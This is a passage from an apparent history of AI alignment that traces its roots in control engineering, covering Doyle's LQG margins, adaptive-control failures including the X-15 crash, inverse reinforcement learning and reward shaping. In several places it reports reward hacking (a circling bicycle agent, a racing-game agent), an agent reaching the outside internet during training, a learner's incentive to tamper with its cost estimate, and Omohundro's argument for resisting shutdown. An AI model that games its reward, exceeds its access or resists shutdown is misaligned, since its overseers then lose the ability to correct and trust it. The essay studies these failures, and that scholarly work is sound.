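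Wendl and colleagues write that keeping cost separate from reward prevents reward hacking, but this is true only of harms that the cost measures, as with the limit on bumps. The limitation matters more for software agents because nobody can map their surroundings in advance. OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 after an agent in it reached the outside internet.

Backup policies also raise the question of whether a learner would resist correction, though none of these researchers pursue it. Wendl and colleagues train their learner in a simulation that ends a run whenever the cautious policy would take over, then credits the learner with a low estimate of what that policy would have earned. This gives the learner an incentive to avoid a takeover whenever it can earn more by itself. They intend this, and it is harmless as long as the learner can avoid a takeover only by keeping the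 estimated cost low. A learner that could alter the cost estimate would have the same incentive to tamper with it. In the gas turbine simulation, the learner controls only the fuel, so it cannot do this.

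## Robust control: keeping a system stable when the model is wrong

Berkenkamp and colleagues' learner takes measurements until it can rely on its model of the pendulum. Control engineers often have to commit to a controller before they have a model that reliable, so they also look for controllers that keep working when the model is somewhat wrong. They were doing this long before MIRI began writing about alignment, so if a wrong model is the same kind of fault as a wrong goal, a large part of alignment research began in control engineering.

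### Feedback and gain margin

A controller uses feedback when it measures the effect of earlier commands before choosing the next one. The delivery robot steers against its distance from the planned route, so its error follows

$$e_{t+1}=(1-bk)\,e_t$$

where $b$ is how strongly the wheels respond and $k$ is how strongly the controller corrects. The loop is stable if errors die out, which here requires $bk$ to lie between 0 and 2.

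If $b$ is 1, corrections of $k=0.5$ and $k=1.5$ both halve the error at every step, though the stronger one overshoots to the other side. The weaker correction tolerates a larger mistake about $b$. With $k=0.5$ the errors grow only once $b$ passes 4, compared with 1.33 for $k=1.5$. Each of these figures is a gain margin, the factor by which the plant's response can increase before the loop becomes unstable. If the plant topples when left alone, like a pole balanced on a cart, there is also a lower limit on its response, because too weak a correction cannot hold it up.

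The linear-quadratic regulator is the controller that minimises a quadratic cost, such as the robot's $J$, when it can measure the whole state of a linear plant. By 1977 engineers knew that, under mild technical assumptions, its continuous-time version always has generous margins. It stays stable if the actuator, which carries out the commands, delivers anything more than half of the intended force. It also tolerates an extra lag of up to a sixth of a cycle.

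### Doyle's counterexample

Few machines can measure their whole state. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator therefore adds a Kalman filter to the linear-quadratic regulator. The filter runs the model alongside the plant and corrects its predictions with each new measurement, and the controller acts on the estimated state. If the plant is linear and the noise Gaussian, this combination achieves the lowest possible expected cost. Engineers did not know whether it kept any of the linear-quadratic regulator's guaranteed margins until Doyle (1978) showed, in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, that it has none.

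His plant has two states, and the controller measures only the first, with noise:

$$\dot x_1=x_1+x_2+w,\qquad \dot x_2=x_2+u+w,\qquad y=x_1+v$$

The dots mark rates of change, $u$ is the command, $y$ is the measurement, and $w$ and $v$ are random noise. Without control, both states grow exponentially. The cost at each moment is $q(x_1+x_2)^2+u^2$, and the disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$. The best controller commands $u=-f(\hat x_1+\hat x_2)$, where the hats mark estimates. The filter corrects each estimate by $d$ times the gap between the measured and the predicted $y$. The two gains are

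$$f=2+\sqrt{4+q},\qquad d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

so if $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 60, $f$ and $d$ are both 10.

Now suppose that the actuator delivers $m$ times what the controller commands, while the filter still assumes that $m$ is 1. Doyle shows that the loop can be stable only if

$$d+f-4+2(m-1)\,df>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+(1-m)\,df>0$$

With both gains at 10, these become $16+200(m-1)>0$ and $1+100(1-m)>0$, so $m$ must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. The controller therefore fails if the actuator is 8% too weak or 1% too strong. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a full stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93. The failure can be slow. With an actuator 2% too strong, an error grows without limit but takes about 16 seconds to double, if the model's unit of time is the second.

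The problem comes from combining the gain $f$ with the filter, since the same gain applied to the true states would keep this plant stable for every $m$ above 0.2. The filter predicts how the plant will respond to each command, and all its predictions are slightly off when the actuator is stronger than the model assumes.

Raising $q$ makes the controller care more about errors and less about effort, and raising $\sigma$ makes the filter expect larger disturbances. Either change gives a more forceful design with a smaller margin:

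| $q$ and $\sigma$ | Gains $f$ and $d$ | Limit if too weak | Limit if too strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 12% | 4% |
| 60 | 10 | 8% | 1% |
| 2,300 | 50 | 1.9% | 0.04% |

Doyle observes that control "folklore" had often treated these same changes as ways to make a design less sensitive to error. He adds that it is easy to construct examples where the margins vanish even though the plant is stable to begin with. An LQG controller can still be robust, but its optimality is no evidence of robustness, so engineers have to test each design, as their predecessors did with older methods.

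He ended by suggesting that designers give up some of the filter's accuracy by adding fictitious noise to its model. This method became loop transfer recovery, which lecture slides from UC Berkeley (2016) credit to Doyle. On his own plant with $q=1$, adding fictitious noise of intensity 1 where the command enters keeps the system stable until the actuator is 1.08 times as strong as the model assumes. At an intensity of one million, the limit rises to about 6. The filter then weights its measurements much more heavily than its model, so it also passes more measurement noise to the actuator.

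### Designing for a set of plants

In robust control, the engineer considers a set of possible plants instead of a single model, and looks for one controller that works on all of them. Suppose the delivery robot's $b$ can be anywhere from 1 to 2, depending on the floor. An engineer who designs only for $b=1$, and doesn't mind hard steering, will choose $k=1$, which removes the whole error in one step. If $b$ is really 2, that controller turns each error into an equal one on the other side of the route, forever. Choosing $k=2/3$ makes correction slower when $b=1$, but leaves at most a third of the error after each step for any $b$ in the range.

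Real models have errors that vary with frequency and over time, so nobody can check the plants one by one. The small-gain condition covers them together. Write the true response as $b=1+\delta$. Every command then has its planned effect plus an unplanned push of $\delta$ times the command, and the controller reacts to that push with further commands. If the pushes are at most $r$ times as large as the commands, and the commands that follow are at most $G$ times as large as the pushes, one trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance by at most $rG$. The disturbance dies out whenever

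$$rG<1$$

For the robot, with $k$ between 0 and 2,

$$G=\frac{k}{1-|1-k|}$$

At $k=1.5$, $G$ is 3, so the loop tolerates any error below 33%. At $k=0.5$, $G$ is 1, and the loop tolerates any error below 100%. This limit is more cautious than the earlier calculation, which allowed a constant $b$ of up to 4, because the condition also covers a $b$ that changes from step to step in the worst possible way.

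$G$ is the height of a peak. A loop amplifies disturbances of some frequencies more than others, and engineers write the largest amplification as

$$\lVert T\rVert_\infty=\sup_{\omega}\,|T(e^{i\omega})|$$

where $T$ gives the loop's response at each frequency $\omega$. H-infinity design, which George Zames proposed in 1981, chooses the controller that makes this peak as low as possible. LQG minimises an average cost, so a high, narrow peak may hardly affect its score even though a small model error at that frequency would be enough to destabilise the loop. Lowering the peak raises the error $r$ that the controller can survive.

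The guarantee covers only the cases in the set. If an engineer allows for a 30% error in grip and the robot loses a wheel, the guarantee no longer applies. But if the set is large enough to include every accident, there may be no controller that performs acceptably, so somebody has to judge how wrong the model could be.

### When the controller does the learning

An adaptive controller is meant to avoid this judgement by adjusting itself to the plant as it runs. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several adaptive algorithms stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew exactly how many stages of lag separate a command from its effect, a number called the plant's relative degree. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues thought this assumption was false for every physical system, and in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*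 (1985) they examined what happens when it is.

In the main simulations, the algorithm assumed a plant with a single lag of one second. The real plant also had two much faster lags, of the kind engineers routinely leave out of their models. One of the controller's two adjustable numbers, $k_y$, set the strength of the feedback. The controller compared the plant's output with that of an ideal model and changed $k_y$ at a rate proportional to the difference between them times the plant's output.

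In one run, the target was constant and a small disturbance made the measured output oscillate. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple while $k_y$ kept drifting. Because the ripple was present in both the error and the output, their product had a positive average, which the controller kept adding up. $k_y$ started at −0.65, and the two neglected lags make the loop unstable at about −17.

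With a constant target, Rohrs and colleagues found this drift at every disturbance frequency they tried, and even with a constant disturbance. A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure. They advised engineers to consider such algorithms only if they could guarantee stability another way, perhaps by switching to a known backup controller. Hans and colleagues later used a similar approach, in which the learner hands over to a backup policy.

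Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, offered another explanation in a commentary printed with Rohrs and colleagues' paper. A constant target provides enough information to determine one number, but the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of values therefore fitted the data equally well, and disturbances could push the controller along the line of such pairs until it reached a dangerous one. Åström proposed using a more varied target at suitable frequencies, or stopping adaptation when the signals carry too little information, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues had already argued that richer signals help but don't fully solve the problem, because even with them the controller may tolerate only an extremely small model error.

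*Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control* (1984) had already proposed a repair, a modified adjustment rule that makes the signals converge if the system starts within a certain region. In the year of the exchange, the two sides jointly published *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985).

### The loss of an X-15

An adaptive controller had already contributed to a death on 15 November 1967, when an X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight and killed its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

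NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a system that raised its gain until the control surfaces began to tremble on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the trembling below a set size. The aircraft therefore responded nearly the same way in thin and thick air, and the designers did not need accurate figures for its aerodynamics. The system flew 65 times, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere.

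Its weakness was that it inferred the right gain from the trembling alone. A large or rapid command could saturate the electronics and hide the trembling, so the system raised the gain beyond the stable limit. The surfaces then swung harder until they moved as fast as their actuators allowed. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, saturation in one could leave the pilot with no control over the other. This had happened briefly on two flights.

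Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the start of the trouble on the last flight to the motor of an experiment on the wingtip. The motor began arcing about a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Adams lost reliable control and instruments, drifted off his heading and went into a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive system started to oscillate at its limits, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft began to break up.

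Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They think that ground controllers could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it early, and that the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the adaptive system off when he took manual control. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise blame a combination of failures in power, flight control and instruments. The accident is therefore good evidence that an adaptive controller can fail in the way NASA describes, but not that adaptive control is deadly by itself. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* proposes a later kind of adaptive controller that accounts for saturated actuators.

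In alignment terms, the trembling was a proxy for stability, and it stopped tracking stability when the electronics saturated. But everyone agreed on what the system was for, and an accurate reading of the aircraft's stability would have corrected the gain. The system also did not resist correction in the sense of the fifth alignment problem, because it had no model of its off switch and no incentive to stay on.

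### Perrier's proposal

Some researchers now want to apply this tradition to alignment research. In the position paper *Out of Control* (June 2025), Perrier argues that optimal control theory should be central to the field. He finds two gaps in existing research. Much of it consists of observations about particular models that are hard to generalise, and researchers have no shared account of how safeguards at different levels affect one another. To address the second gap, he proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from hardware up to society, each with its own measurements and controls.

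His toy example links the layer where a language model is trained to the layer where people observe its behaviour:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-u_t+\xi_t,\qquad y_t=c^{\top}w_t+v_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of the model's parameters, $u_t$ is the change that training makes to them, $y_t$ is a single score for behaviour, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are noise. The vector $c$, which Perrier assumes to be known, says how each parameter affects the score. The aim is to keep $y_t$ close to a target $y^*$ that some policy has set, such as a limit on toxicity, by minimising

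$$J=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\left[(y_t-y^*)^2+w_t^{\top}Q_w w_t+u_t^{\top}Ru_t\right]$$

where $Q_w$ and $R$ are weights. This is an LQG problem, and Perrier solves it with a Kalman filter and a regulator, which he says are jointly optimal. Optimality is the property that Doyle showed to be no protection against model error. Doyle's example runs in continuous time and Perrier's in steps, but Perrier gives no margin for his version. A small-gain guarantee would need a bound on how far a real network departs from these two linear equations, and he doesn't supply one.

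His control law, $u_t=-K_w\hat w_t$, also omits the target $y^*$. It uses the estimated parameters and steers them towards zero, unless they are measured from their target values. An extra term would fix this, but no change to the algebra could establish whether $y^*$ is the right target or whether the toxicity score measures what people object to.

Perrier responds to the objection that language models are too large and nonlinear for control theory. He argues that control theory was built to handle uncertainty and that even approximate models can give useful bounds. That is a fair reason to try it, and Safe RLHF already uses feedback by raising and lowering its multiplier with measured harm. But the feedback loop controls the cost model's score, so it can keep that score exactly where the designer wants it even when the cost model misjudges answers about lock picking.

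He also considers Goodhart's law, the objection that a formal target invites gaming. He replies that this affects every method that optimises, and that control theory at least has tools for adversarial conditions, such as minimax optimisation, which prepares for the worst case. If he is right, a wrong goal can be treated as another uncertainty about the plant.

### A wrong goal as a wrong model

Doyle's margins shrink as the design becomes more forceful, and a language model's answers can get worse as training pushes its reward higher. In both cases, optimisation relies more and more on a description that is only roughly right. Both remedies limit the optimisation. Doyle accepted a less than optimal filter, and some researchers stop raising the reward once a more trustworthy score begins to fall.

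The mathematics also carries over. Let $\theta$ stand for what people really want, and suppose the designer knows only that it lies in some set $\Theta$. A robust policy then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ J_\theta(\pi)$$

The delivery robot can go through the lobby (10 points, 0.2 expected bumps) or the back corridor (6 points, no bumps). If the designer is unsure whether a bump is as bad as losing 10 points or 30, the lobby is worth 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 points at worst. The corridor is worth 6 either way, so it is the robust choice. This helps the designer, who no longer has to guess the exact penalty.

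But the robot spoils a recording on 30% of its trips along the corridor. If the designer had allowed for a penalty of up to 30 points for this, the corridor would be worth 6 − 0.3 × 30 = −3 at worst, and the robust choice would be the lobby. Preparing for the worst case helps only with harms that are in $\Theta$, so Perrier's reply covers only gaming that the designer has already imagined in some form. An engineer's set of plants has the same limitation, and the X-15's designers did not foresee everything.

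A wrong model shows up in the engineer's measure of performance, but a wrong goal may never do so. When the robot's wheels grip too well, its errors grow and the cost $J$ rises, so the engineer can see that something is wrong. When the robot throws parcels through office doors, it still collects its 100 points, and the score looks excellent. Rohrs and colleagues' drifting controller is the nearest case to a model error that stays hidden, since its output looked acceptable for a long time, but the error it was built to reduce eventually grew without limit.

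What people want can be treated as a fact about the world, which makes a wrong goal partly a wrong model of people. Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about the human objective relies on this idea, and researchers can check a reward model's predictions about human choices. A system that already aims at what people want will behave better as its beliefs about them improve. But somebody has to give it that aim and specify what counts as evidence. Soares and colleagues describe a system that drugs people into satisfaction, and better beliefs about people would only make that system more effective at the wrong thing.

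A wrong model and a wrong goal are therefore different kinds of fault, even though one mathematical method can deal with part of both. The engineering view of history still holds for the fourth alignment problem, failure when conditions or the model differ. Doyle and Rohrs and colleagues posed that problem precisely, decades before *Concrete Problems*, and they were neither philosophers nor independent writers. Doyle wrote his note at Honeywell, an engineering company, and Rohrs and colleagues were mostly at an MIT laboratory for information and decision systems. But this work did not also pose the first problem, the wrong objective. A control engineer can learn $b$ by sending a command and measuring how far the robot moves, but evidence about the goal has to come from people. One way to get it is to infer what people wanted from what they do, as Kalman's inverse problem does for controllers.

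## When engineers doubted the objective itself

Nobody needs to infer a goal from people's behaviour unless they suspect that the goal they wrote down is wrong. Norbert Wiener, a professor of mathematics at MIT, raised that suspicion in 1960. He and his colleagues had developed cybernetics, the science of feedback and control, during the Second World War. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, traces the field to their work on a new kind of anti-aircraft cannon.

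### A purpose put into the machine

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. People often concluded from this that a machine must always remain open to human interference. Wiener answered with the example of IBM's checkers-playing machines. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed weights to features such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning machine stops from time to time to work out which weights would have corresponded best to won games, then plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the IBM machine could beat its programmer.

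Wiener thought it quite possible that such machines would one day control the button in a "push-button war". Programmers would have to train one on a war game, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there were enough real wars to learn from. If the rules for winning that game differ from what the country wants, he warned, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

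More generally, he expected bad results whenever two very different agencies work towards a common purpose without fully communicating what it is. He illustrated this with stories in which magic carries out requests literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son.

The rest of Wiener's argument uses control theory to explain why timing matters. Human supervision is a feedback loop, so it needs timely information as well as the power to act. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because they get no signals about the position of their own bodies. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch can learn too late that it should be used. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt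 before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000, a six-month delay leaves about 720,000 unsold. A factory ten times as fast, with the same sales, would leave about 17 million.

Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere effectively once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". This is the first alignment problem, the wrong objective, and Wiener posed it four decades before Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*.

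He did not pose the fifth. The operators he describes fail to stop the machine because they are slow or badly informed, and the machine gains nothing by hindering them. He comes closest in a passage on slavery, where he observes that owners want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that no slave can be completely both. He supposes that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated duller Roman masters. But he gives no reason why a machine built to make bottles would try to dominate anyone. Omohundro gave one in 2008, arguing in effect that such a machine can't make bottles once it is switched off, so preventing the shutdown serves its goal.

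Wiener's argument relies on delay and missing measurements, which belong to the science he founded. This makes it harder for defenders of the outsiders' case to dismiss him, like Good, as a mathematician speculating outside his normal research. That objection fits his remedy better, because he gave no method for checking a purpose and only advised using "the full strength of our imagination" to examine where new techniques may lead. He saw a general danger but treated it largely as a moral problem, and in a later book he linked the evaluation of human purposes with ethics and religion.

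### Optimal and good

Kalman's theory of optimal control, published in the same year as Wiener's article, gives engineers a procedure to follow once somebody has chosen the cost. Engineers had suggested using such methods to regulate industrial plants near a steady state by minimising a quadratic index, a cost of the same form as the delivery robot's $J$. In *Good, bad, or optimal?*, Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971), at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology, argued that such control is usually not feasible, and that where it is feasible it can have serious defects.

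This is a claim about one method for one kind of task. It doesn't imply that engineers were pursuing the wrong goals, since a controller can have a serious defect for reasons unrelated to its purpose. Doyle's regulator, for example, is defective because it depends so heavily on an exact model.

The claim requires a standard of quality other than the index. If the index included everything an engineer cares about and the model were exact, any other controller would be worse than the optimal one, so nobody could call the optimal one seriously defective. Rosenbrock and McMorran's title also distinguishes a good controller from an optimal one.

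An engineer who finds a defect can change the weights, repeat the calculation and look at the result. If the delivery robot steers so sharply that parcels slide off, the engineer raises $\rho$, the penalty on steering, until the ride is smooth. The engineer uses the cost function only to produce candidate controllers, and chooses between them by judging the ride. This process, called tuning, works well as long as somebody inspects each result and knows what to look for. It would not have helped Wiener's factory owner, who saw the result six months late.

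### Which costs make a controller optimal?

In 1964 Kalman reversed the usual calculation. He started with a controller and asked for all the costs for which it would be optimal. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, had published on an inverse problem in control a year earlier. Kalman gave a complete analysis for linear plants with a single control variable, measurable states and quadratic costs. A plant with one state is enough to show the idea:

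$$\dot x=x+u,\qquad u=-kx$$

Without control, $x$ grows exponentially. With feedback, $\dot x=-(k-1)x$, so $x$ dies out whenever $k$ is greater than 1. Let the cost be

$$J=\int_0^\infty\left(q\,x^2+\rho\,u^2\right)dt$$

where $q$ is the price of error and $\rho$ the price of effort. Starting from $x=1$, the state at time $t$ is $e^{-(k-1)t}$, and the total cost is

$$J(k)=\frac{q+\rho k^2}{2(k-1)}$$

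The best gain is the one where the slope of this function is zero, which gives

$$\frac{q}{\rho}=k^2-2k$$

A gain of 3 therefore implies a ratio of 3. Whoever chose it acted as if squared error were three times as bad as squared effort. A gain of 1.5 implies a ratio of −0.75, so the cost would have to reward error, and Kalman's problem does not admit such costs. The controller is nevertheless stable. Its weakness is that it corrects so gently that the error persists and the effort adds up:

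| Gain | Total squared error | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A gain of 2 is better than 1.5 on both counts, so no sensible weighting of the two can favour 1.5.

Every gain above 2 is optimal for some quadratic cost. A gain of 30, for example, is optimal if error is weighted 840 times as heavily as effort. An engineer who is told that a controller is optimal therefore learns very little until she knows the ratio and whether anyone wants it. This supports Rosenbrock and McMorran's distinction.

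The calculation also recovers only the ratio of the weights, so weights of 3 and 1 give the same controller as 30 and 10. The ambiguity is worse if the cost need not be quadratic, because $135x^4+u^4$ also makes a gain of 3 optimal. Under this cost, doubling an error makes it sixteen times as bad, compared with four times under the quadratic one. Observing this controller cannot show which cost its designer had in mind, but the difference matters when someone uses the recovered cost on another plant. For a plant that stays put when left alone, $\dot x=u$, the optimal gain is about 1.73 under the quadratic cost and about 2.59 under the other.

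Even the gain of 1.5 is optimal for a cost of about $1.69x^4+u^4$, so whether behaviour counts as optimal depends on which objectives the observer is willing to consider.

Kalman treated this as a question about which costs and controllers go together. The problem became closer to alignment in the 1960s, when researchers applied it to people steering machines by hand, because the unknown cost was now a person's own. They assumed that the operator was trying to optimise something. If a tired operator corrects with a gain of 1.5, the quadratic formula gives −0.75, as if she preferred to be off course, when the more likely explanation is fatigue.

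### Inverse reinforcement learning

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell ask Kalman's question about Markov decision processes: given optimal behaviour, what is the reward? *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) credits the idea to a 1998 paper by Russell.

Ng and Russell begin by describing every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the discounted reward that the observed policy $\pi$ collects from state $s$ onwards. In the simplest case the reward depends only on the current state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the proof that $\pi$ is then optimal exactly when

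$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s')\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$. In words, no other action would lead on average to a better next state. The observer knows the transition probabilities and looks for rewards that satisfy all these inequalities.

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a junction where it can turn left to a desk or right to a charging station, and it stays wherever it ends up. If it turns left, the inequalities require only that the desk's reward be at least as high as the charger's. Rewards of 100 for the desk and 0 for the charger fit, but so do 0 and −50, which would mean the robot is avoiding the charger. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit. According to slides from the University of Toronto, a reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, and the method assumes the expert behaves optimally.

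*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from the Indian Institute of Science, explains that researchers get a usable answer by adding a second criterion. Maximum-margin methods, among which the lecture includes Ng and Russell's, prefer rewards that make the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the desk gets 1 and the charger gets −1. The researcher's criterion made the charger's reward negative, though nothing in the robot's behaviour showed an aversion to charging.

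Ng and Russell's stated purpose was to help machines acquire skills from demonstrations and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising, rather than to improve safety. Slides from McGill University (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples of such systems.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were more open about distrusting hand-written rewards. They observed that it may be difficult to specify exactly how to trade off the different things a driver wants. They assumed that an expert maximises a weighted sum of known features, and gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown standard, even though it may never recover the weights. For example, if a human courier averages 20 deliveries and 1 bump a day and a robot averages 19.9 deliveries and 1.02 bumps, their scores differ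 by at most 0.12 for any weights between −1 and 1.

This is the closest these engineering traditions came to a method for Wiener's problem, because the system gets its evidence about the purpose from people. But the designer still has to list the features. If the list contains only deliveries and bumps, the robot can match the courier on both and still spoil recordings. Abbeel and Ng also treat the difficulty of writing down a reward as a practical problem, and don't suggest that a capable system might do great harm by maximising a slightly wrong one. Russell made that connection later, when he took up alignment.

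### The bicycle that rode in circles

Other researchers at the time added to rewards instead of inferring them. If a goal is far away, an untrained agent that acts at random may almost never reach it, and so gets almost no reward to learn from. Reward shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology, gives extra rewards for partial progress.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

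Suppose the reward is 1 point per metre of progress towards a goal 1,000 metres away, with no penalty for moving away. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres back, so each lap earns 60 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points for progress. Circling has earned more by the 17th lap, and the agent can keep going.

Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their own reward function was rewarding the bicycle for riding in circles. They knew the fault lay in the objective and not in the learning, but described it as something that went wrong in a first attempt. Their explanation accounts for this bicycle's behaviour but does not tell other designers which extra rewards are safe.

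### Why potentials cancel around a loop

A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which ones are. They assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to the reward for each move

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Their theorem is that adding $F$ never changes which policies are optimal.

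Klassen demonstrates this with a bicycle that moves along a row of four positions. Every move between positions loses 1 point, future rewards are not discounted, and reaching the goal from the last position earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it does best by never finishing. If the bonus instead comes from giving the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gains an extra 3 points, but a step back loses them, so going back and forth loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

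The same cancellation happens on any path, because each potential enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. After $n$ steps the extra reward comes to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and a loop adds exactly zero. With discounting, the amount added depends only on the first and last states and the number of steps. Over an endless run the last state's term vanishes, so every policy loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, and the ranking of policies is unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) relates this to conservative vector fields in physics, such as gravity. A hiker who returns to her starting point has climbed exactly as far as she has descended.

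The theorem also has a converse. Any change to the reward except adding a potential-based reward or multiplying the whole reward by a positive number may lead to worse policies, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. Ng and colleagues use this to explain several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping, which come from extra rewards that are not based on potentials.

A designer still has to find a helpful potential. The ideal one is the best total reward obtainable from each state, but finding that means solving the task. Ng and colleagues experimented with rough estimates of it. On a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time, they used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In practice the gain may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal improvements in learning speed on a humanoid robot, though the results depended much less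 on the size of the extra rewards than they did with ordinary bonuses. This is what one would expect from the theorem, since a potential multiplied by ten is still a potential and leaves the best policy unchanged, while multiplying an ordinary bonus by ten may change it.

The theorem also limits inverse reinforcement learning. Because adding potentials leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, observing that behaviour cannot reveal whether the reward contains them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* catalogues such ambiguities for different kinds of data, so that researchers can tell which ones matter for a given use. A hidden potential does no harm if the aim is to find the best policy, even in an environment with different transition probabilities. The two cost functions that both fit a gain of 3 are a more serious case, because they have different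 optimal controllers on a different plant.

### When the original reward is wrong

The theorem guarantees that adding potentials to a reward doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, whether or not the original reward is right. If the delivery robot earns the most reward by throwing parcels through office doors, throwing them remains optimal after any potential-based addition.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that also went in circles, but for a different reason from the bicycle. The agent could keep increasing its reward without finishing the race. Removing a badly designed bonus would have stopped the bicycle's circling, but here the fault was in the game's own score. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the problem. Another idea was to infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games, although that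 inference could itself be faulty.

The theorem would explain the circling if we treated the points as a kind of shaping and finishing the race as the true reward. But a designer could apply it this way only after working out that finishing was what mattered, and by then she would have discovered without the theorem's help that the objective was wrong.

Mistakes in the original reward seem to be common. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) checked the rewards, excluding any shaping, that researchers had used to train simulated drivers, and found flaws in nearly all of them. They expect the same checks to be useful for cost functions and performance measures in general.

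Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, had already made the original reward itself something to choose, in 2010. They judge a reward $R$ by a separate measure of success $S$, and look for

$$R^*=\arg\max_R\ \mathbb{E}\left[S\mid\text{the agent learns from }R\right]$$

The best reward for a limited learner may differ from $S$, because the learner may need a reward for exploring. This separates the reward from the designer's purpose more clearly than the shaping theorem does. But $S$ is also a formula that a designer can get wrong. In the evolutionary setting, it stands for reproductive success.

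Since engineers did doubt the objective, the outsiders' case cannot rest on the idea that they took it on trust. Yet only Wiener presented a wrong objective as a general danger. His warning concerned machines that people cannot stop in time, which helps explain why the others did not do the same. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle existed in a simulator, where they could watch it circle, change the reward and start again, and an engineer who disliked a controller could usually choose new weights. When correction is that easy, it is reasonable to treat a bad objective as a tuning or mathematical problem. None of these researchers asked whether the system itself might have a reason to make correction harder.

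## What digital evolution exploited, and how its researchers saw it

Randløv and Alstrøm could watch their bicycle ride in circles, but a run of digital evolution produces far too many candidates for anyone to watch. One of Sims's runs, with 300 creatures and 100 generations, scored about 24,000 creatures in total. Researchers therefore relied on an automatic score, which often rewarded something they did not want. The rival histories differ on whether researchers saw this as a general problem or only as a series of faults to repair.

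### Why a search meets the loophole first

The fitness function is an evolutionary algorithm's only information about what the researcher wants. The algorithm treats two candidates with the same score as equally good parents, even if one performs the task and the other exploits a gap in the formula. Which kind appears first depends largely on how common each is.

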